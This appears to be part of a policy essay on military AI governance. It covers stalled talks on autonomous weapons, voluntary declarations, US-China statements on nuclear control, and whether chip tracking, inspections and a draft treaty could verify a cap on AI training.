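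In the 2025 talks, Israel, Russia and the United States also objected to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Russia called it subjective, and the United States said humanitarian law did not require it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Yet the Pentagon's directive requires human judgment in similar terms, which suggests that the United States objected at least partly to being bound.

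Innovation is another likely motive. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop these weapons. Armies also rely on partial autonomy already. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) notes that many drones in Ukraine use AI to steer themselves over the last 500 metres to a target.

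The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, replies that the existing rules are too general. As Anews explains, someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where. This makes it hard to judge in advance whether an attack will be lawful. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict, bans those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. Cordula Droege, its director for international law, says that some lines must never be crossed, above all the targeting of human beings by machines, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026).

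Campaigners warn against delay. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute expects the weapons to spread to criminals and other non-state groups because they are easy to buy or even build. Stop Killer Robots also complained that the conference shut observers out of many of the discussions.

The American argument for flexibility is reasonable for technical matters such as testing, where a rule written in 2027 could soon be obsolete. It is weaker against a ban on targeting people, which would not need revision every time the software improved. The argument about speed is also odd, because under the American timetable the first version of the voluntary text would have appeared two years after the seven states' draft treaty. Ratification could have taken at least that long, but states that wanted to move faster could have applied the treaty's rules before it took effect.

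### Voluntary declarations and summits

States have found it easier to agree on unenforceable principles than on enforceable ones. In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. At the summit, the United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Further summits followed in Seoul and in A Coruña, Spain.

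| Text | States that endorsed it | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60, including the United States and China | Russia, Israel |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024, led by the United States | Russia, China |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60, including the United States | Russia, China |
| Summit declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending | United States, China |

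The Political Declaration is the most practical of these texts. States that endorse it agree that their armed forces should review the legality of AI weapons, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, train operators, test systems throughout their life, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Some of these commitments apply to development as well as use, because they cover how engineers design and test a system. None of them limits how capable a system may be or how much compute an army may use to train it.

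Support fell between Seoul and A Coruña, even though the texts committed governments to little. The United States declined to endorse the voluntary principles at A Coruña, although it had written its own three years earlier. Some delegates blamed strained relations between Washington and Europe. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments face a prisoner's dilemma because they want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while Russia and China move quickly. That reasoning explains reluctance to accept binding rules better than refusal to sign principles that a government could later ignore.

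### What the United States and China have said together

The best-known agreement between the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, came when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and said that both countries should develop military AI prudently. The statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification. It limits one use of AI but does not restrict development.

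Human control over nuclear launch decisions was easier to agree on than a rule about autonomous weapons, partly because only two governments had to accept it. Neither is known to have wanted a machine to make the launch decision, so neither gave up a plan or a weapon. Each side also had a selfish reason to keep humans in control, even if the other did not, because it would probably suffer nuclear retaliation if its own AI system launched a missile by mistake.

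The wording of the Lima sentence was also narrow. The Seoul blueprint, which China had declined to endorse two months earlier, called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision. That could cover AI that analyses radar data and warns of an attack. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself, so a president could keep the final say while relying heavily on a computer's warning that missiles were on the way.

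In June 2026, Trump rescinded the Biden-era rule on human control of nuclear launches, which had helped support the American side of the commitment domestically. The Senate's defence bill would partly restore the rule.

The two governments have also agreed to talk about AI more generally. An earlier official dialogue met in Geneva in May 2024 and produced no joint commitments. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". It is unclear whether the next exchange, due by November, took place, and whether military systems are on the agenda. The agreement to talk does not limit either country's AI development. An incident channel could still be useful to both armed forces, for example if an AI agent broke into a military network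 and the victim had to decide quickly whether the other government had ordered the intrusion.

### From autonomous weapons to AGI

None of these texts caps the development of general AI. An army could comply with all of them and still train an AGI, provided it tested the system carefully and kept it out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

The failure in Geneva supports the sceptics' premise about motive. The United States refused a binding rule on weapons for which it already has a policy, and China would not commit itself either. If leaders see AGI as just another military technology, but a more powerful one, they have even more reason to refuse a limit on it.

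Autonomous weapons mainly endanger enemy soldiers and nearby civilians, while the army that owns them gets most of the benefit. A government that leads in such weapons can therefore gain by avoiding limits on them. A state that lost control of an AGI would be among the victims, which makes the danger more like that of an accidental nuclear launch. American and Chinese leaders agreed about the nuclear danger within two months of disagreeing in Seoul.

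The consensus rule that stopped the seven states' proposal also would not block an agreement on AGI that began with only the United States and China.

The Lima statement is nevertheless weak evidence that the two countries would accept a cap on training. It required neither to give up anything it wanted, whereas a cap would mean giving up what some officials believe could be a decisive lead. Each country would also have more to fear from cheating. If China secretly automated its launch decisions, it would mostly endanger itself, but if it secretly trained an AGI and kept control of it, the United States could lose the race because it had kept the agreement.

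## Whether a secret military AI project could be detected

A state that cheated on a cap on AI training would have a lot of equipment to hide. Suppose its army wants to train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the amount at which California's law begins to apply. It has 100,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's widely used H100, and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 a second, so the run takes about 145 days. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other overhead, the site needs 150 megawatts, about as much as 140,000 American homes. Nobody knows how much compute AGI would take, so this is only an example of a very large run.

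### What outsiders could notice

A site of this size needs a substation, high-voltage lines and cooling equipment, and its waste heat shows up in thermal satellite images. The project also needs specialists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that probably only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced models. A foreign intelligence agency could notice if many of them left their jobs or stopped publishing at about the same time.

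Smaller runs are harder to find. Scher and colleagues propose banning any run above 10^24 FLOP, a limit 500 times smaller than the example. The example's 100,000 chips would pass that limit in seven hours, but an army could also reach it in 145 days with 200 chips drawing 0.3 megawatts. The table applies the example's assumptions to other sizes and shows how useful Scher and colleagues think satellite images and electricity data would be to a foreign government looking for the chips.

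| H100-class chips | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Satellite images | Electricity data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 7 hours | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 3 days | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 29 days | Somewhat useful | Not useful |
| 100 | 150 kW | 289 days | Not useful | Not useful |
| 16 | 24 kW | 5 years | Not useful | Not useful |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are less confident about the middle of this range. They estimate that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts of power, and think a state could probably hide a site that small. They also expect developers to get better at dividing one training run among distant sites, so a project that needs 100,000 chips may not need one huge building. They therefore advise governments to track the chips rather than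 rely on finding data centres.

Training is also becoming more efficient. Both works cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, and Scher and Thiergart add that each year's chips perform about 1.6 times as many operations per watt as the previous year's. If both trends continued, an army could match the example's 150-megawatt run with 31 megawatts after one year, 6.5 after two and 1.4 after three.

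Without a treaty, rivals would use the same improvements as a small hidden project in much larger runs, so the project would fall behind. A treaty that stopped all large runs would remove this disadvantage, because no legal competitor could pull ahead. In the working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues conclude that states probably cannot enforce a fixed limit on compute or AI capability indefinitely. They expect states to eventually need defences against the restricted systems, and see verification partly as a way to gain time to prepare those defences.

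### Tracking and inspecting chips

Chip tracking would show how many AI chips each country has and where they are. New chips are fairly easy to follow because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. A central registry of each chip's owner and location would need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart knew of no such registry in 2024, but they think states could set one up in less than a year.

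The main difficulty is chips that companies have already sold. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for the example, although many of these chips presumably run ordinary commercial services. A registry would also miss chips from a factory unknown to inspectors, and it would record where each chip is but not what it does.

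Inspectors could check the registry by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. They could start immediately if states agreed. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear sites. But routine inspectors visit the sites that a state has declared, and a covert project would not be among them. Some treaties therefore also allow challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits requested by another member, but these help only if someone already has a reason to suspect a particular place.

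### Checking what declared chips are doing

Once inspectors know where chips are, they still have to establish whether anyone is using them for a banned training run. Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others. Three of them use hardware and three depend on people. The hardware layers are:

- **Features built into chips.** A chip would keep a signed record of its work, which inspectors could test without seeing the model itself.
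- **Network taps.** Devices outside the chips would copy the data that passes between them, and inspectors would compare it with what the operator had declared.
- **Sensors.** Meters would measure power use and similar signals to estimate how much work the chips had done. Inspectors would then repeat some of the declared work on computers that both sides trusted, to check that it accounted for the total.

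None of these methods was ready to use against a determined state in 2025. Nvidia and others already build some of the necessary security features into their chips, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot project to test models confidentially. But Baker and colleagues expect that a state could still defeat the current versions. Scher and colleagues think robust monitoring inside chips would take two to five years to develop. Network taps and sensors have an advantage because engineers could add some versions to existing chips.

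A cruder method may be available sooner. With current techniques, chips must exchange much more data to train a model than to run a finished one. If inspectors allowed only slow connections between small groups of chips, a data centre could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only small changes to existing equipment, plus physical access to check it. Training methods that needed less communication between chips would make this method less effective.

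All this equipment monitors chips that inspectors already know about, so it can reveal a secret project only indirectly. If inspectors can show that nearly all the world's AI chips are doing something harmless, few are left for a secret project. However, the share they account for would have to be very close to 100%. If there were, for illustration, ten million H100-class chips and inspectors accounted for 99% of them, the remaining 100,000 would be enough for the example.

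### Looking for a hidden site

Governments already use satellites to watch each other's military construction, and they could look for data centres in the same way. Images can show a large building, its power lines and its heat, and electricity records can confirm how much power it draws, but neither shows what the building is for. An aluminium smelter uses about as much power as a large data centre, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter to confirm that none is a disguised data centre. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six layers of verification.

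People who work on a project can report things that no image shows, such as what the chips are training and who ordered it. To collect this information, states could quickly set up staff interviews and programmes that protect whistleblowers, both of which have precedents in arms control. How well these work depends on how many people know about the breach and how loyal they are. Someone who fears that AGI could kill everyone has a strong reason to speak, but the tens of thousands of people who worked on Soviet biological weapons kept the details secret for 14 years.

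The last layer is national intelligence, which includes spies, intercepted communications and hacking. It already exists and needs nobody's permission. But outsiders can't tell how effective it is, and a government may be unable to prove an accusation without exposing its source. Other countries would then have to trust the accusation without proof.

Several weak detection methods can be strong in combination. If each of the six layers had a 20% chance of catching a breach in time, and they worked independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.8^6, or about 74%. That is well above the one-in-three chance that deterred cheating in the first version of the two-state game, though slightly below the 78% needed when a lone builder expects a much larger prize. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", but this may be too generous for a military project, because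 the same secrecy rules keep inspectors out and stop staff from talking. If only two layers worked, the chance would be 36%.

### Why military sites are the hardest case

Armed forces keep legitimate secrets in the same kinds of places where they might hide a banned project. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is one reason arms control is so rare. Inspectors need enough access to judge whether a state is complying, but the same access can expose weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a war. A state will accept inspection only if it fears cheating by its rival more than it fears the rival's inspectors. Some treaties fail because no level of access is both informative enough for one side and safe enough for the other.

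The trade-off between verification and secrecy would be especially sharp at a military data centre. To decide whether a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. Daley points out that the answers would also reveal how quickly the country could gather computing power in a crisis and which sites do national-security work. A rival could learn more from even harmless-looking records by combining them with satellite images and hiring data, or by storing them and analysing them years later with better AI. Improvements in AI analysis would therefore help inspectors but also make inspections riskier for the country being inspected.

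Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, explain that the problem is worse when outsiders cannot easily tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and when the technology is deeply embedded in ordinary industry. Missiles in silos are easier to monitor on both counts, since they are large, stay in one place and look like nothing civilian. Biotechnology is harder to monitor because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets. This is partly why the treaty on biological weapons still has no inspectors, although its members also disagreed about export controls and defensive research.

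Daley places AI between the two. A large cluster is a visible industrial installation, but the same chips can serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency on the same day. A military exemption would therefore make verification harder. If a treaty capped companies' training runs but exempted armies, inspectors would have to find out who each large run was for, which they could not tell from the chips. If the cap covered everyone, they would only have to find out whether the run was too large. They would still need some access to military sites, which could expose secrets.

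Earlier treaties suggest ways to limit what inspections expose. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the exits of certain former missile factories for 13 years, and could weigh vehicles and sometimes X-ray them, without entering the factories. For data centres, Daley wants monitoring that reveals only whether a state is complying and lets that state check what inspectors have collected. Baker and colleagues describe computers that would take in a large amount of secret data and release only a result such as "pass". Nobody has yet shown that such a system would be safe from a hostile state. Scher and Thiergart more simply advise governments not to put AI data centres inside sensitive military facilities.

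### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two countries needed on-site inspections of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that would have required inspectors.

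Daley stresses that neither number came from seismology. Seismologists could estimate roughly how many tremors would remain unexplained, but only governments could decide how much doubt to accept. Citing Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, he writes that opponents of a full ban seized on a real but difficult way of muffling an explosion and argued that any chance of cheating was too much. Supporters replied that a cheat would run a serious risk of being caught. Politicians could fight over a compute cap in the same way, since someone can always imagine a training run that inspectors might miss.

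Daley warns that these pressures could feed each other. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves the other state with more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the treaty in the other state use that doubt to demand stricter inspection, which makes the first state fear spying even more. He recommends that the two countries test monitoring equipment together before they negotiate, so that they can at least agree on what it detects and what information it leaks. Scientists did this for nuclear tests and developed much of the monitoring system for the later comprehensive ban, but it took them two decades.

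The 1963 outcome also suggests that states could compromise on AI by banning only what they can detect without inspectors. If satellites can reliably find 10,000 chips in one place, for example, a treaty might cap training at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the most that 10,000 chips could perform in 145 days. Both governments would find this easier to accept than foreign officers in their military data centres. But after 1963 the nuclear powers moved their tests underground and kept developing new warheads. AI developers could likewise continue below the cap, with methods that improved every year.

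### A draft treaty without a military exemption

Scher and colleagues chose a much stricter approach. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and their draft turns a proposal much like Yudkowsky's into 15 articles. Its purpose is to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition of member states, and a technical body would run the inspections. The draft sets these limits on training:

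| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it first, and it may use only listed methods |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

Scher and colleagues describe these numbers as guesses that would need more study. The ban's threshold would be slightly below the compute that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model (3 × 10^24 FLOP), and 50 to 100 models had already exceeded that threshold by mid-2025. People could keep using these models but could not train them much further.

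Members would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into sites they had declared to the technical body, which would make the limits enforceable. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The draft also bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips, so that technical progress doesn't undermine the cap.

Unlike the EU's AI Act, the draft has no military exemption. Each state promises not to exceed the limits or let anyone in its jurisdiction exceed them, so a defence ministry is under the same cap as a company. The draft treats any unauthorised project above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its stated purpose. But at sensitive sites, the technical body could rely more on automatic monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues expect that armies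 and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and admit that other members may think special treatment is unfair.

A member that suspected a breach could demand an explanation, which the accused state would have to give within five days. The executive council could then order a challenge inspection, and the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours. The draft allows up to 20 of these inspections a year in each country, far more than the seven the United States wanted in 1963. If all went smoothly, inspectors would arrive within a week or two. A large cluster could pass 10^24 FLOP before then, but a model trained with that much compute would be no more advanced than existing ones. Inspectors could still interrupt a 145-day run if someone noticed it early.

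If the council found a breach, it could call for sanctions or require the state to give up its AI hardware. As a last resort, the draft permits "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A member with credible evidence could take these actions against a state inside or outside the treaty without waiting for the council, and the other members promise not to retaliate. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters, so it could not lawfully keep them for an AI race after leaving.

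### Objections to the draft

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own military sites, because the council initially consists of those two countries and can order a challenge inspection only if both agree. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries rely on their own intelligence, and refusing an inspection would itself look suspicious. But a government that could not inspect would have to choose between trusting its rival and punishing it on incomplete evidence.

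The threat of force is as doubtful here as in the MAIM scheme, because a treaty clause would not make nuclear powers more willing to fight each other. A promise not to retaliate would also mean little once missiles had hit a data centre in China or the United States. The clause is more believable against a smaller state that could not strike back. Scher and colleagues reply that leaders who understood the danger would act, and that stating the threat openly makes it more likely to deter.

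A third difficulty is that the draft depends on a ban on research, the part inspectors are least able to check. A training run needs thousands of chips, but a few people with ordinary computers might find a better algorithm. The draft provides for interviews with researchers and for auditors inside certain organisations, but Scher and colleagues concede that small efforts would be hard to notice. If secret research found a way to train models with far fewer chips, an army could use it, and the tracking system would lose much of its value.

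Training compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. Developers can make an existing model more capable without training it further by letting it work longer on each problem. Scher and colleagues concentrate on training because they judged in August 2025 that existing models could not obviously speed up AI research by much. If an army already had a model that could do AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor how it used the model, which they consider much harder than detecting training.

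Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign. They suggest starting with declarations, hotlines and exchanges of data on large training runs. Daley examines a similar bargain, in which both countries declare large runs in advance and let the other monitor them, but neither has to stop. This would reduce the risk of surprise and be much easier to accept. But it appeals only to governments that expect a small lead to be temporary, because a country that believed it was about to gain a decisive advantage would not want to warn its rival.

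### Whether AGI is easier to hide than a bomb

Later writers have made versions of McGinnis's argument about garage research. In 2023 Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison contrasted nuclear weapons, which need extensive infrastructure, with AI, which is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, repeat the contrast as one reason AI is harder to control.

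A state that secretly trained one of the largest AI models would have to obtain tens of thousands of chips from a very short list of factories, then house and power them for months, much as a state that enriches uranium has to build and run a plant. Goertzel and Pitt's contrast between a breach of an AGI ban and a nuclear test is therefore out of date for these models. The better comparison is with the years of work before a test. At that stage, a frontier AI project may be about as visible as a nuclear one.

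Some differences still make a secret AI project easier to hide than a nuclear one. Nuclear material emits radiation that inspectors can measure. Under the 1987 missile treaty, they used a neutron detector to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Chips look much like other computer parts, and Fujimoto and Benz note that nobody has a comparable instrument for recognising a dangerous AI system before it does harm. A finished model is also easy to copy and takes up little space, so inspectors who arrive after training has ended may find nothing they can usefully destroy.

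The biggest difference from nuclear weapons is that secret AI projects could become harder to detect as methods improve. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium for a bomb, and no discovery will let a state build one from a thousandth of it. No comparable minimum amount of computing power is known for AGI. Detection would work best against a project that had to start soon and needed a huge cluster, and worst against one that could wait for cheaper methods. McGinnis was wrong about the scale of the leading projects, but if training keeps getting cheaper, his picture of AGI research in a garage could become more accurate than it was when he wrote.

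## Whether a military could build AGI without private developers

A state that was willing to cheat and able to hide it would still need the ability to build AGI. The premise about capability is that a military could do so without the companies that regulation restrains. Those companies currently own most of the chips, employ most of the specialists and train the models that armed forces use.

### Chips and money

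Governments used to own the most powerful AI supercomputers. The leader in 2019 was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 27,648 chips. By March 2025 it was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI. Colossus had 200,000 chips, a hardware cost of about $7 billion, and more than 50 times Summit's performance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled public data on about 500 such systems and found that companies' share of their total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. The public sector's share includes civilian laboratories like Oak Ridge, so armed forces have only part of it.

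These figures cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing and would not include a secret military cluster. But they also leave out about 85% of the chips that the largest companies own. A military could therefore have a large secret cluster, but militaries probably don't have enough of them to be ahead of the companies.

Companies also spend far more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on AI data centres, by a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, requested $102.5 billion for new technology in fiscal 2027, but more than half of this is for drones. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides it as follows:

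| Item | Request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | Drones, defences against them, logistics and training |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Data centres and chips, partly government-owned |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | $2.4 billion | Classified |
| AI "pace setting" projects | $0.5 billion | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |

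The drone money, which appears to account for most of the jump from $225 million to $55 billion that Senator Ernst described in May, would do little for AGI. The infrastructure money could do much more, although it is only a sixteenth of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. Other published figures may overlap with it, so adding them could count the same money twice. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan for secure, government-owned data centres and their first chips, and Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* covers a single procurement line.

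Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip, including other hardware. At that price, the $46 billion the Pentagon requested would buy 1.3 million chips, 13 times as many as in the example of a large training run. Pilz and colleagues found that the cost of the leading system grew by a factor of 1.9 each year. If that growth continued, the cost would reach about $25 billion by March 2027. That one request could therefore pay for one of the world's largest AI supercomputers. However, the Pentagon also wants to use the money for regional centres near its commands, facilities that contractors own and run, and portable computers in containers. The request mentions training only once, as a "strategic training core", which could mean adapting models that companies have already built.

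The United States can afford a military AGI project, but Congress has not approved the money for even the computers. The request depends on a $350 billion reconciliation package, which the Senate could pass by simple majority. House appropriators called this way of funding defence "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. In November 2026 Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a package of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of it into the ordinary defence bill, but their priorities were missile defence, drones and munitions.

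### Where the researchers work

Stanford University's AI Index found that about 71% of people who completed AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2022 went to work in industry and 20% stayed in academia, leaving less than a tenth for government and all other destinations. Armed forces also lack people who understand the technology well enough to write rules for it, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025).

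A government could offer high salaries, but many of the best candidates would struggle to get a security clearance. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. Officials might relax the rules in an emergency. The Manhattan Project depended on refugees from Europe, including Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, but it also employed Klaus Fuchs, who passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

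A well-funded newcomer can quickly become a frontier developer by hiring experienced researchers. Musk founded xAI in 2023 with researchers from established laboratories, and within two years it had a model close to the best. But xAI could recruit openly, offer its staff shares and hire people without clearances, none of which a secret military project could do.

### What armed forces use now

The Pentagon mostly buys access to commercial models. On 14 July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with leading American AI companies (CDAO, 2025). MeriTalk reported that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each got one worth up to $200 million to develop AI agents for military tasks. The contracts bought the use of existing models and help in adapting them. The full $800 million would pay for only about a ninth of the hardware in xAI's Colossus supercomputer.

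In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a portal for more than three million military staff and contractors. It began with Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Those versions may handle sensitive but not classified data. For classified networks, the Pentagon made separate agreements in 2026 with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon, according to MPost's *US War Department Partners With SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, And Other AI Firms*. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* adds Oracle to the list and reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also provide the computers that run the models.

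The Pentagon can replace any one of these companies. After a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models by September 2026, Emil Michael told reporters (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake because the leading company can change from month to month. A limit that covered only one company would therefore barely affect the Pentagon.

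Government users also lag behind private ones. One official told Vincent that Claude, which he paid for himself and used at home, let him do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let him build agents or connect it to his email. Even an organisation with access to frontier models can be slow to use them, which suggests it would struggle to build better ones.

### Looking for a military frontier model

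No military is publicly known to have trained its own frontier model. Most known military language models are adapted from civilian ones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Defense Llama, by the American company Scale AI, and ChatBIT, by researchers in China's People's Liberation Army. Both teams adapted versions of Llama, which Meta had released for anyone to download. In March 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was training a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations, with help from reservists who worked at technology companies. That is closer to independent development, but the unit wanted a tool for understanding Arabic dialects and did not need to match the best general models.

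According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, companies would train copies of their models on material such as surveillance reports, inside secure data centres. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would rarely see it. The Pentagon would first test the method on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. It would have less need for this arrangement if it already had its own frontier model, though one agency can easily be unaware of another's secret programme.

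Secrecy limits what the public record can show about military AGI projects. The United States publishes only the total of its intelligence budgets, which exceeds $100 billion a year, so it could easily hide the roughly $3.5 billion that the hardware for a 100,000-chip cluster would cost. It would be much harder to hide the chips themselves or the researchers' absence from other work. The public record is therefore fairly good evidence against a military project on the scale of Colossus, but poor evidence against a small team improving a copy of someone else's model.

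### Building, contracting or taking over

A government that wanted its own AGI could build an organisation from nothing, hire companies to do the work, or take over the companies or their chips. Limiting what companies may develop would affect each option differently.

A military would be slow to build AGI from nothing, but a limit on companies might speed it up. If the law stopped the largest training runs, companies would have spare chips to sell and engineers would be looking for work. The military might also be able to start from existing models, which a development limit would not remove. Nvidia's Nemotron models, which the Pentagon has arranged to use, are open for others to inspect and modify. A foreign military could also copy a closed model. Michael told senators in May, The Cipher Brief reported, that China was "distilling" American models, which means training a cheaper model to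 imitate their answers. Copying helps a follower more than a leader, though, because it provides only a starting point, and someone still has to make the next advance.

The most familiar way for a military to build AGI would be to hire companies. Even the Manhattan Project depended on contractors such as the chemical company DuPont, which built and first ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford. A contractor would bring its own staff, chips and methods, so the military would not have to recruit or learn much. But a limit on companies would also constrain this approach the most. A company that may not exceed a cap on training compute cannot exceed it for the military either, unless the law exempts government work, and legislators could write that exemption in one sentence.

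Taking over a company would work only if its employees stayed. A government can seize a data centre in a day and might obtain a finished model. It would have much more trouble making several hundred researchers invent something, especially if they opposed the project or had job offers abroad.

### What American law can compel

The US government's main power over unwilling suppliers comes from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept orders he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before its other orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. The government could probably use these powers to get Nvidia's chips ahead of commercial customers, or to reserve time on a cloud company's computers. Most of the powers lapse unless Congress renews them every few years.

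Other parts of the Act let the government offer financial incentives and collect information. The Pentagon's 2027 request includes $23.6 billion under the Act for loans, purchase commitments and similar incentives to expand production, none of which would compel anyone. President Biden's October 2023 executive order used the Act's information powers to make developers report on training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

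The Act's power to impose orders excludes contracts of employment, so the president can't use it to make AI researchers work for the state or stop them from resigning. The regulations under the Act also let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform. An AI company could argue that it sells access to its models and has never trained one to order. The government would answer that training models is what the company does. It is uncertain which argument a court would accept. The penalty for wilful refusal is a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, so only the prison term would worry the head of a large company.

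The Act also does not allow the government to seize a company. The original version let the president requisition property, but that power expired in 1953. In April 1952, when a strike threatened supplies for the Korean War, President Harry Truman tried to seize the country's steel mills without relying on any statute. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Another law lets the president take over certain plants during a war, or when war is imminent, if their owners refuse orders for military supplies. Congress wrote it with factories in mind, so a court would have to decide whether it covered a data centre.

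Congress could go much further and pass a law for AGI that nationalised the largest computing clusters, as long as the government compensated their owners. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was a similar law. It gave a civilian commission ownership of the country's fissile material and control of the plants that made it.

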